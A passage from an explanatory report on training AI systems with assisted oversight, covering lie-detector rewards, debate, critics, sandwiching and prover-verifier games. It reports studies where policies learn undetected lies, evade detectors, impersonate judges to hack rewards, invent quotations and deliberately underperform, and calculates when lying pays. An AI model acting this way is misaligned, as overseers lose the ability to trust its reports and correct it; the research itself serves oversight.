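where R is the reward, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the policy's answers differ from those of the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model would write a certain evasive answer once in 1,000 attempts and the policy always writes it. D is then the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69, which is less than the one point by which an undetected lie beats the truth. With β = 0.5, the penalty is about 3.5, and the lie no longer pays.

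*Avoiding AI Deception* reports that when the detector caught about 68 per cent of lies, raising the penalty β from 0 to 0.5 lowered GRPO's deception rate from a peak of 95 per cent to as little as 25 per cent. When the detector caught about 91 per cent, β mattered much less. Under the weakest penalties, the policies lied in one repetitive format, so a person reading several answers together would have noticed something wrong.

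This protection works only if the reference model is fairly honest. It may also be hard to keep in commercial training, because a strong penalty limits everything the policy can learn. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models were already using smaller and smaller values of β.

### The objection that detectors teach evasion

Rewarding a low detector score can strengthen honest answers, but it can also strengthen lies that the detector misses. If the model learns to lie in this way, the developer has a dishonest model and a detector that no longer works on it. Even if the model learns to be honest, a low score is weaker evidence than before, since training has selected for low scores. Many safety researchers would therefore keep tools that read a model's internals out of training and save them for independent tests.

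Cundy and Gleave accept much of this. They say that optimising against a monitoring measure is generally unwise, and that SOLiD leaves an incentive to lie whenever the lie will go undetected. They studied it because they expect developers to adopt similar methods to save money, perhaps without recognising the risk. Even a developer who only shows raters a "deception alarm" is using a version of SOLiD.

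In a 2026 post, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda replies to those who call the practice "the most forbidden technique". He does not know whether using it in the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a clear mistake not to do the research to find out. The SOLiD results support his position, since neither people who favour a general ban nor people who favour general approval would have predicted both the 93 per cent and the 8 per cent in the table.

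In earlier experiments by other researchers, penalising written reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat taught models to disguise the reasoning. Using detectors directly as a reward during reinforcement learning caused similar problems, although enough KL regularisation or a suitably weighted penalty prevented them. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) give the more specific reply that SOLiD avoids these problems by using the detector only to label data.

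The detector reads the activations of the original model, not those of the policy in training, so the policy gains nothing by disguising its internal processing. But it can still learn to word lies in ways the detector misses, because the reward model learns from the labels which lies succeeded. The GRPO policies of 2025 did this, even though their detector was not used after labelling. Many of their lies still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught some of them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave also recommend monitoring the finished policy with a separate detector that was not used in training.

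### Larger models

More capable models could make SOLiD work better or worse. Their activations separate truthful from deceptive answers more clearly, but their reward models learn the evaluators' weaknesses more accurately. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested five Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and six of Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted β during training so that every policy moved about equally far from its reference model.

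They measured undetected deception, the share of all answers that were deceptive but not flagged by a detector with a fixed threshold. Among the Llama models, at a 99 per cent catch rate during labelling, this share fell from 34 per cent in the smallest model to 14 per cent in the largest. The trend was statistically robust for Llama at catch rates of 80 per cent and above. For Qwen, it was clear at 90 and 99 per cent but not at 70 per cent or below.

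Better detection was probably not the only cause. Across the experiments, the final policy lied more when its reward model favoured undetected lies and when its reference model was already deceptive, and in most comparisons the two factors mattered about equally. Larger reference models lied less to begin with, which offset their reward models' stronger preference for undetected lies at catch rates up to 80 per cent. The 14 per cent is only approximate, because GPT-4o again judged the answers and disagreed with a human on 7 of the 50 that the researchers checked. They also ran few experiments on the largest model.

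The lies in DolusChat are unusually easy to catch without a lie detector, because the conversation contains the facts that contradict them. In their summary of the study, Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor reading the text would do better than one reading activations. The same is true of the coding agent when its log contains the error message. A detector would be more valuable for claims that can't be checked against a record, such as whether the agent recognised a risk. The experiments didn't include any such claims, or any models that reason at length before answering.

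### How many answers people have to review

A detector saves expert time only if it flags few honest answers. For Llama, a detector trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3 per cent of honest DolusChat answers when its threshold was set to catch 90 per cent of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested detectors trained on other data. One trained on 612 simple true and false statements flagged 14 per cent of honest DolusChat answers at the same catch rate.

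Take 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are lies. This proportion is an assumption, and the catch rate is 90 per cent in both rows.

| False-alarm rate | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged | Total reviews | Reviews that find a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 900 | 27 | 927 | 97% |
| 14% | 900 | 1,260 | 2,160 | 42% |

If each review takes fifty minutes, the time OpenAI's contractors typically needed for code, the experts' work rises from about 770 hours to 1,800. Both detectors miss the same 100 lies. For Qwen, detectors trained on other data flagged between 43 and 67 per cent of honest answers. At those rates, it would be simpler to review every answer.

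A detector can also fail on familiar subject matter if a different model wrote the answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on DolusChat's original answers and tested it on new answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When set to catch a high share of the lies, the detector also flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Training the detector on answers from the model it will be used on fixes this, but requires paying experts to label those answers.

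These labels can cost more than the reviews they save. If a fraction f of answers are lies and the detector needs n examples of lies, the experts must read about n/f answers to find them. Cundy and Gleave add the later reviews to obtain a total of

n/f + N(df + a(1 − f)),

where N is the number of answers in the dataset, d the catch rate and a the false-alarm rate. With N = 120,000, f = 10 per cent, n = 300, d = 80 per cent and a = 5 per cent, the total is 3,000 + 15,000 = 18,000 reviews. The same number of random checks would cover only 15 per cent of lies, too few to remove the incentive to lie. But when half of all answers are lies, as in the main experiment, SOLiD needs so many reviews that random checks would also make lying unprofitable.

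A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, skips the expert review and gives every flagged answer a score of −1, so honest answers that set off the detector are punished as lies. In a preliminary test by Cundy and Gleave, deception rose again at catch rates above 90 per cent, where false alarms became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no significant increase in deception over standard SOLiD, even with a mismatched detector that flagged up to half of honest answers. But they did not measure the training's effect on the model's other abilities, and a model punished for many honest answers might become less useful without lying more.

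The threshold needs to be set carefully. In the 2025 study, a detector set to flag 0.1 per cent of honest answers caught about 68 per cent of lies, and one set to flag 1 per cent caught about 91 per cent. The 0.1 per cent setting would avoid only 81 unnecessary reviews per 9,000 honest answers, but it falls in the range where GRPO policies mostly lied. Cundy and Gleave set their thresholds using about 300 examples that were not used to train the detector. Even if a detector flags none of 300 honest answers, its true false-alarm rate could be about 1 per cent, so it takes thousands of labelled answers to tell these two settings apart by their false alarms.

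## Testing assisted labels before training on them

A badly set detector threshold, an unreliable critic, or a debate that the judge can't follow can teach a policy to lie. Developers can find many of these faults before training by having overseers judge answers whose correct labels are already known, then comparing the verdicts they reach with and without help.

### Setting up the comparison

The test has four steps:

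1. Collect answers like those the policy will produce, each with a reliable verdict. For the coding agent, experts could work out from complete logs whether each report was true.
2. Add planted lies, and pair each one with an honest report on the same piece of work.
3. Have one group of overseers label the cases with help and another group label them without it, at the same cost.
4. Count missed faults and false alarms separately.

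Experimenters plant lies because ordinary data contain few proven ones. If a test program failed to start, for example, they can write one report that says the tests passed and another that admits the failure. They need the honest report too, because assistance that only makes overseers more suspicious would catch more lies but also penalise more honest admissions.

Planted lies have to be good enough to fool someone, because help that exposes clumsy lies may fail against a policy that training has made persuasive. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an experiment in which non-programmers judged what a piece of code would output while language models argued for right or wrong answers. The researchers dropped it after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were too poor at arguing for wrong answers to easy questions.

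Assisted and unaided labels should be compared at equal cost because a developer could spend the same money in other ways. If an assisted label costs three times as much as an unaided one, the fair comparison is with a majority vote of three unaided raters. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, voting alone made the unaided raters more accurate.

The test also needs enough cases. If an overseer catches 80 per cent of lies, a test with 50 planted lies measures that rate with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 200 lies, the margin is about 6 points. If policies switch from lying to honesty as abruptly as Cundy and Gleave found when detection improves, 50 lies would be too few to show whether the overseer catches enough lies to make a policy honest.

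### Scoring non-experts against experts

Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a version of this test called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group supervises the model using any help except the experts', and the experts then score the result. For example, people who can't program might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any human, except that the experts can tell when they have been fooled.

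In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story that participants had only five minutes to consult. The researchers did not retrain the model, and they used existing answer keys instead of experts.

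| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with unlimited time (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Help from the model closed about 55 per cent of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions, and about 63 per cent of the gap on the stories. But each figure for people is an average over only four participants. The researchers excluded one more person from each task because these two scored 84 per cent on the exam questions and 89 per cent on the stories without help, and so were no longer non-experts. The exclusions fit the design, but they make it harder to see cases where help is useless. Participants learned the right answer after each question, which overseers of a truly difficult task never would.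 The exam questions had no time limit, and conversations with the model averaged eleven turns, so the assisted answers probably took longer.

Help also made people overconfident. Their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54 to 80 per cent. On 84 of the 100 questions, the participants' combined answer had a confidence of 99 per cent, the highest possible, but only 81 per cent of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept false claims because the model made them sound plausible. A developer who seeks a second opinion only on labels that overseers are unsure about would miss these errors.

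Researchers still use sandwiching. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to non-experts who direct a model as it writes software requirements. But sandwiching assumes that the experts know more than the non-experts. On a moral question, the two groups may disagree because they have different values, and then the experts' verdict can't be treated as the correct answer.

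### Five pairs of debater and judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested training labels directly in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, with models in every role. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. The critic, a copy of the proposer, decided whether the solution was right and argued for that view. A weaker model then judged the solution correct or incorrect. Unlike the debaters in most earlier experiments, neither side had to defend a position it considered wrong. The comparison was consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The judge could always see the whole problem and the proposed solution.

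The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks with hidden tests and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and must reproduce a new grid exactly. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight even when one kind is rarer. Let m be the number of missed faults and a the number of false alarms. For each kind of answer, the F1 score is

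F1 = 2c / (2c + m + a),

where c is the number of answers of that kind that the judge labelled correctly. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

The published percentages for Gemini 3 Flash correspond to 120 puzzle answers, 45 of them wrong. After consultancy, it approved 22 wrong answers and rejected one right answer. Its F1 scores were 0.667 for wrong answers and 0.865 for right ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.766. After debate, it approved 10 wrong answers and rejected no right ones, and its macro-F1 rose to 0.906. A judge that approved everything would label 62.5 per cent of these answers correctly but have a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

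The last two columns of the table are shares of all answers. The three figures in each cell are for the judge without arguments, after consultancy and after debate, in that order.

| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1 gain, debate over consultancy | Wrong answers endorsed (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 17.0, 16.0, 8.7 | 4.7, 3.5, 3.4 |
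| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 13.3, 18.3, 8.3 | 10.8, 0.8, 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 16.0, 27.7, 18.5 | 21.0, 2.5, 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 13.0, 13.5, 13.5 | 3.7, 4.6, 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 11.3, 13.3, 14.9 | 13.8, 10.3, 7.5 |

With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points, so gains for the three successful pairs range from about 7 to 16 points. In these pairs, debate reduced endorsements of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with consultancy.

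Suppose a training run uses these labels on 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong. The table gives shares of all answers, so the effect is larger as a share of the wrong ones. At the rates for the three successful pairs, consultancy would reward between 147 and 211 of the 300 wrong answers, and debate between 67 and 140. With debate, each pair would reward about 70 to 83 fewer wrong answers than with consultancy, but would still reward many.

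The result for the Claude pair depends on the baseline. Without any arguments, Opus 4.5 endorsed fewer wrong answers than it did after debate, but it also rejected about 35 per cent of the right ones. Hearing the proposer's defence eliminated most of those rejections but also made the judge accept more wrong answers. After a single critique with no further debate, endorsements of wrong answers were 19.2 per cent of the total, higher than with no help, while rejections of right answers fell to 0.8 per cent.

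The researchers consider missed faults more serious than false alarms, because a missed fault teaches a policy that flawed work is acceptable, while a false alarm only withholds a reward. But false alarms also weaken the incentive to admit failure. Suppose Opus 4.5 treated lies as it treated wrong answers, and honest admissions as it treated right ones. If an honest admission were worth 0.2 and the penalty for a detected lie equalled the reward for an undetected one, Opus 4.5 judging alone would have to catch about 61 per cent of lies for honesty to earn more reward than lying. It would catch 60 per cent. With one critique, it would catch only about 51 per cent, but its lower false-alarm rate would reduce the threshold to 41 per cent, so honesty would earn more reward.

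### When a critic helps the judge

The researchers conclude that debate helps only if the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone, and only if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The critic–judge gap is the difference in classification skill between the two models, measured in macro-F1. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge scored 0.66 alone and 0.85 with the critic's opening argument, while the critic's own verdicts scored about 0.86. Two pairs gained nothing because the critic was about as good as the judge or slightly worse. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone wasn't enough to help the judge.

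In all three successful pairs, a judge that saw the critic's argument scored within three points of the critic. A developer who cared only about accuracy could therefore drop the judge and use the critic's verdicts as labels. The weaker judge is worth keeping if the developer has more reason to trust it than the critic, for instance because the critic is a copy of the model in training. But the critics in this experiment were trying to be right, so it did not test whether the judges would resist a critic that was trying to mislead them.

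The researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether each judge had checked the claims itself. Judges in the successful pairs had done so for 78 to 100 per cent of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge's rate was 67 to 82 per cent without a critic and only 16 to 31 per cent with one. The smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67 per cent without a critic to 25–53 per cent with one. No person had checked these ratings, so the drops are more reliable than the exact figures.

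In one transcript, a program had to build a tree-shaped network with a given number of nodes and a given total of branch sizes. For three nodes, the total cannot be below 5, but the program accepted 3 and 4. Without the critic, the Qwen judge repeated the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the lower limit, the judge derived it again, tried a new case and rejected the program. In a transcript for a different problem, a critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was zero. The gpt-oss judge wrongly answered that the program had a special line for zero, and approved it with 99 per cent confidence. In a dispute about the coding agent's tests, a judge like this might cite a line of the log without opening the log.

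Critics can mislead a judge by mistake. They objected to a right answer in at most 1.7 per cent of cases on the logic puzzles, but in 3.0 to 10.7 per cent on code. In a typical false objection to code, the critic traced the program by hand, left out a step and reported a bug that did not exist. A judge that doesn't run the program can easily accept such a trace.

With only five pairs, the explanation remains a hypothesis. In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic lacked an advantage and the judge stopped checking, so the experiment can't show which failure mattered more. The three successful pairs were also the most capable. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that these three pairs improved in mathematics too, and describes the requirement more simply as a minimum level of capability in the judge. The critic and judge in each pair came from the same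 family of models, and a reader of the paper suggested that the critic might therefore overlook the same errors as the judge. The researchers thought this likely and promised to test pairs from different families.

### Cheaper ways to get the same gain

Most of debate's benefit came from the critic's opening argument. When the researchers left out all later speeches, judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict as in the full debate on 94 to 99 per cent of problems, and their macro-F1 did not change significantly. A single critique was cheaper than consultancy for four of the five pairs and cost about the same for gpt-oss. For the Claude pair, it cost $0.76 per puzzle, compared with $1.48 for consultancy and $1.55 for the full debate. These costs exclude the proposer's solution, which all three methods need.

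The researchers tested whether a critique helps merely because a second model has spent time on the problem. They ran a double consultancy on the two Qwen pairs, in which two consultants each wrote and defended their own solution. This made no significant difference for the larger pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one, so extra computation doesn't explain the result on code. They did not run this control on the logic puzzles.

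A developer who trusts a larger model as a judge can get most of the improvement by using it instead of assisting a smaller one. When the researchers replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had acted as proposer and critic, macro-F1 without any arguments rose from 0.66 to 0.80, and debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

Part of the original gain also came from the judge's instructions, which were to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own check of the program. When the researchers removed these instructions, the 35-billion-parameter judge's score after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score after debate hardly changed. The instructions had made consultancy, the comparison method, perform worse, so the researchers consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate for this pair. Removing the instructions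 lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because more of its verdicts became unreadable. The researchers did not repeat the test on the logic pairs, whose gains may also depend on the instructions.

### Faulty answer keys and missing ones

A test of labels can fail because the ground truth is wrong. In earlier experiments, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges endorsed 90 per cent of supposedly wrong answers after debate and 30 per cent when they saw only the answers. The researchers later blamed the tasks. An automated review found problems in 646 of the 1,140. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. For 1 to 10 January that gives ten dates, but the task's test accepted only nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge agreed,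 so the answer key wrongly counted this as a missed fault. Faulty keys may not explain all of the earlier failures, since judges had also tended to endorse plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong.

Even an accurate answer key may cover only the final answer. In a pilot debate on mathematics, the proposer reached the right number using an unproved claim, and the critic accepted the claim without checking it. Both would count as successful when scored against the key. A policy rewarded using such labels could learn that nobody checks its reasoning.

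The proposers in these experiments were trying to solve the problems, so their wrong answers were mostly honest errors. To measure how well assistance exposes lies, experimenters need cases with a record of what the model had seen, such as the error message in the coding agent's log. They can make the cases harder by hiding that log from the overseers and using it only to score the overseers' verdicts.

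Contest programs and logic puzzles also have answers that a computer can check, so a developer can use those checks as the reward without a judge. Assistance matters more for work such as designing an experiment, which has no answer key. The researchers suggest that a critic could point out a hidden assumption or a confounding factor in such work, but they did not test this. A developer can check a small sample of this work against experts or later outcomes, though neither is as reliable as a hidden test.

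### A checklist before training

The researchers recommend auditing a small labelled sample of the intended tasks and using debate only where the critic has a clear advantage. A fuller audit for lies and harmful actions would include these checks:

1. **Answer key.** Have an expert review the cases where assisted overseers and the key disagree, along with a random sample of the rest.
2. **Baselines.** Compare the help with the overseer alone, with several overseers voting and with a better overseer, at equal cost and with equally careful instructions.
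3. **Critic–judge gap.** Score the critic's verdicts and the unaided overseer's on the same cases. If the critic is no better, replace it.
4. **Checking.** Count how often the overseer runs the code or opens the log before deciding. If the rate drops when a critique is present, change the instructions or the overseer.
5. **False critiques.** Plant some critiques that excuse lies and others that attack honest reports, and measure how often the overseer believes them.
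6. **Weakest category.** Calculate the catch rate for each kind of lie, and use the lowest one, together with the false-alarm rate for honest admissions, to work out whether lying pays.
7. **Fresh cases.** Keep some cases away from the people who design the help, and repeat the audit on the policy's own answers during training, because the policy may learn lies that nobody thought to plant.

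## Training on the assisted signal

Once the labels have passed an audit, a developer can use them as rewards, preferences or demonstrations. The choice affects how much of the overseer's time the training takes and how strongly the training pushes the policy towards the overseer's mistakes.

### Rewards, preferences and demonstrations

With direct rewards, the assisted overseer scores the policy's reports during training. The scores always concern the policy's current behaviour, but the overseer has to score reports as fast as the policy writes them. If judging a report takes ten times as much computing as writing it, scoring every report means the run needs about eleven times as much computing.

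Developers can save most of that cost by having the overseer compare a sample of reports in pairs and training a reward model on the preferences. Comparisons also cancel some errors. An overseer in a generous mood scores two similar reports too high, and the difference between the scores may be mostly noise, but the mood matters much less when the overseer only has to say which report is better. However, the reward model also makes mistakes, especially on reports unlike those in the sample.

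A policy trained on demonstrations imitates the assisted team's own reports, so it gains nothing by fooling anyone. Researchers who favour imitation ask what rewards could add if the assisted team can already write reports as good as the developer wants. Those who favour rewards reply that some good actions work for reasons nobody can easily discover. For example, a change might make a program faster for reasons that would take weeks to explain. A team that demonstrates only what it understands would never demonstrate that change. Rewarding measured speed would allow the agent to learn it, but would also reward tampering with the timer. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how much performance a developer would lose by relying on imitation, and partly about whether an overseer can learn everything relevant that the agent knows.

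### Doubtful cases and vague reports

Assisted overseers still get some reports they can't judge. If the developer drops these from training, nothing discourages lies that merely create doubt. If the developer gives them a middling reward, a confusing report becomes safer than a clear lie. It is better to send a random share to an expensive reviewer and give those verdicts extra weight. Reviewing one doubtful report in five and counting each verdict five times pushes the policy in the same direction on average as reviewing them all, but with more noise. The developer can review a larger share of high-stakes cases, such as those with deleted files, and reduce the extra weight to match.

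False alarms create a different problem, because an agent can avoid them by saying nothing checkable. The coding agent might write only that it "made changes to address the issue". Let v be the reward for such a vague report, h the reward for a detailed honest admission, c the penalty for a flag and f the false-alarm rate. The detailed admission earns more than the vague report only if

f < (h − v) / (h + c).

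With h = 0.2, c = 1 and v = 0, the false-alarm rate has to stay below 17 per cent. In the earlier split-evaluation example, the 20 independent checks together wrongly flagged 18 per cent of sound reports, which is enough to make vagueness the better choice. If users like the vague message enough to raise v to 0.1, the limit falls to about 8 per cent.

A developer can make vagueness less attractive by requiring every report to name the commands the agent ran, their results and any deleted files, and by treating a missing entry as a fault. If a vague report then scores −0.5, the limit rises to 58 per cent. The developer can also keep the full penalty for lies that the log proves and use a smaller one for suspicion. With a penalty of 0.2 for suspicion and v = 0, the limit is 50 per cent. But where the overseer can only suspect a lie, the smaller penalty also means that the catch rate needed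 to deter lying rises from 40 to 67 per cent, even without false alarms.

### Why accurate labels can fail under training

Labels that are accurate on today's reports can fail because training changes the reports. In the earlier example of two kinds of lie, the overseer catches 90 per cent of claims about tests that never ran, but only 20 per cent of false claims about what the tests covered. With the same rewards as before (1 for an undetected lie, −1 for a caught one, 0.2 for an honest admission) and no false alarms, the averages are

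tests that never ran: 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8

false coverage claims: 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

honest admissions: 0.2.

In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each round multiplies the frequency of each kind of report by e raised to that kind's average reward, then rescales the frequencies to total 100 per cent. The starting frequencies are assumptions.

| Rounds of training | Honest admissions | Claims about tests that never ran | False coverage claims | Share of all lies caught |
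|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 36% | 4% | 83% |
| 3 | 80% | 2% | 18% | 28% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.3% | 33% | 21% |
| 10 | 22% | Under 0.1% | 78% | 20% |

An audit before training would find a catch rate of 83 per cent, about twice the 40 per cent needed to deter lying. Training seems to work for the first three rounds, as the share of dishonest reports falls from 40 to 20 per cent. But by the tenth round that share has risen to 78 per cent, even though the overseer is no worse at catching either kind of lie.

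A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, so it stops this process partway. In this model, the policy ends up with the mixture from round five when the penalty strength β is 0.2, and the mixture from round ten when β is 0.1.

The calculation doesn't require the agent to plan an attack on its overseer. The agent may write coverage claims for an unrelated reason, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to them. A monitor that searches the agent's thoughts for an intention to deceive the overseer could find nothing, because the search for weak spots happens in training.

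### Refreshing the labels and retraining the critic

The usual remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's latest reports and retrain the critic on the lies it missed. Suppose this raises the catch rate for false coverage claims from 20 to 60 per cent, so that their average reward falls to −0.2. If the developer retrains after round five, about 6 per cent of reports are dishonest five rounds later, compared with a third five rounds later if the developer waits until round ten. Someone also has to notice the new lies before the critic can learn from them, which takes a more careful review than the one that missed them.

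In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI built this retraining into a game using grade-school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger model, the prover, learned to write solutions in one of two roles. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on solutions from the original prover and all later ones, so that its training covered both old and new tricks.

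Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a convincing wrong solution. The researchers also attacked the verifiers with separately trained sneaky provers. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier that had used about a hundredth of the prover's training computation. Verifiers another ten times smaller remained exploitable until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. This is a reason to be cautious about using a copy of the policy as its critic.

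The game also affected how easily people could check the solutions. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each one. Solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer became harder to judge, and eventually almost unintelligible. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. Sneaky solutions became harder to judge, though this result comes from a pilot with design flaws.

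The helpful prover, trained to write checkable solutions, reached about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only for correctness. This loss is known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by having one model solve the problem and training a second to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing its answer. The solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9 per cent, while the prover from their version of the original game was right only 22.3 per cent of the time. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be a second model that turns its record of the work into a report that supports every claim with a line from the log.

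Both games need known answers to train the verifier. A developer could play them on coding tasks where rerunning the tests shows whether a claim is true, but would have to hope that the resulting honesty carries over to claims that nobody can check this way.

### Training debaters and critics

Debaters can be trained without an answer key because the judge's verdict supplies the reward. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used the judge's confidence as the reward for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that debated copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge. The researchers generated two speeches for the same side of a debate and estimated how confident the judge would be in that side after each. They then trained the debater with a modified form of direct preference optimisation. It multiplies the two confidences by a constant and converts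 them into a target probability with the Bradley–Terry formula. With a constant of 5 and confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, the target for preferring the first speech is 73 per cent. Ordinary preference labels would record only which speech won, not by how much. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over this training. When the researchers trained consultants, which argue without an opponent, judges did not become more accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

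Two years later, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried full reinforcement learning on harder material. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they used competition mathematics to train a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. In debate, the model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

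In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to add commentary to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90 per cent of solutions contained this commentary when training was 30 per cent complete, and almost all did by 60 per cent. Meanwhile the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

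With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. The peak itself was slightly higher, 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 per cent

of the gap. The lasting accuracy is worth more than the two points. On a task without an answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop.

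Some of that stability may come from less intensive training. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solution writer, so at the same step the debating policy had been under less pressure to exploit the judge than the baseline. This difference would not readily explain the higher peak, however, and the baseline policy had learned to exploit the judge early in training. A comparison at equal learning rates would show how much of the delay is due to the critic.

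The critic also exploited the judge. In preliminary runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words, enforced by a penalty, prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the policy's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

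Instructions had little effect on any of this. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. The critic often conceded early in training, but it earned reward only when the solution lost, so it soon objected to nearly everything. The critic still had to be trained alongside the policy, since preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline.

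The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to under fifty words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution. A rebuttal from the solution's writer kept the judge more accurate and nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge. With the normal judge, a rebuttal gave no advantage, consistent with the finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that most of the benefit came from the opening critique. Software that marks genuine quotations, as in the earlier story debates, would stop the invented ones with fewer resources than another round of argument.

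In another test, the prompt told the policy to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction as well, with or without a critic, and accuracy peaked at about the usual level. This is a mild test of misalignment, since the easiest way to earn reward was to ignore the instruction and solve the problem.

### When the policy withholds good answers

Reinforcement can only strengthen answers that the model tries. Suppose a model that deliberately underperforms gives a good answer once in 1,000 attempts. A group of eight samples then contains a good answer less than 1 per cent of the time, so even a perfect overseer would rarely have one to reward. If the overseer is weak, the model is likely to find a persuasive wrong answer before it finds a good one.

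Ryd and colleagues tested this problem with a model trained to give plausible wrong answers when instructed to, as described in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*. They then tried to recover its full ability in mathematics, science and programming, using much weaker models as supervisors. Reinforcement learning alone mostly failed because the model learned to fool the supervisor. Supervised training on the weak supervisor's own answers, followed by reinforcement learning, recovered 88 to 99 per cent of the model's performance. The supervised training apparently stopped the model from consistently answering wrongly, so it began to produce good answers that reinforcement learning could reward.

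This is evidence for combining demonstrations with rewards, even when the demonstrations are worse than what the model could produce. But the method depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use. When the model could tell them apart, recovery in mathematics with the weakest supervisor fell from 88 to 36 per cent. The researchers had also deliberately trained the model to underperform, and underperformance that arose on its own might be harder to remove.

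### Errors that training never rewarded

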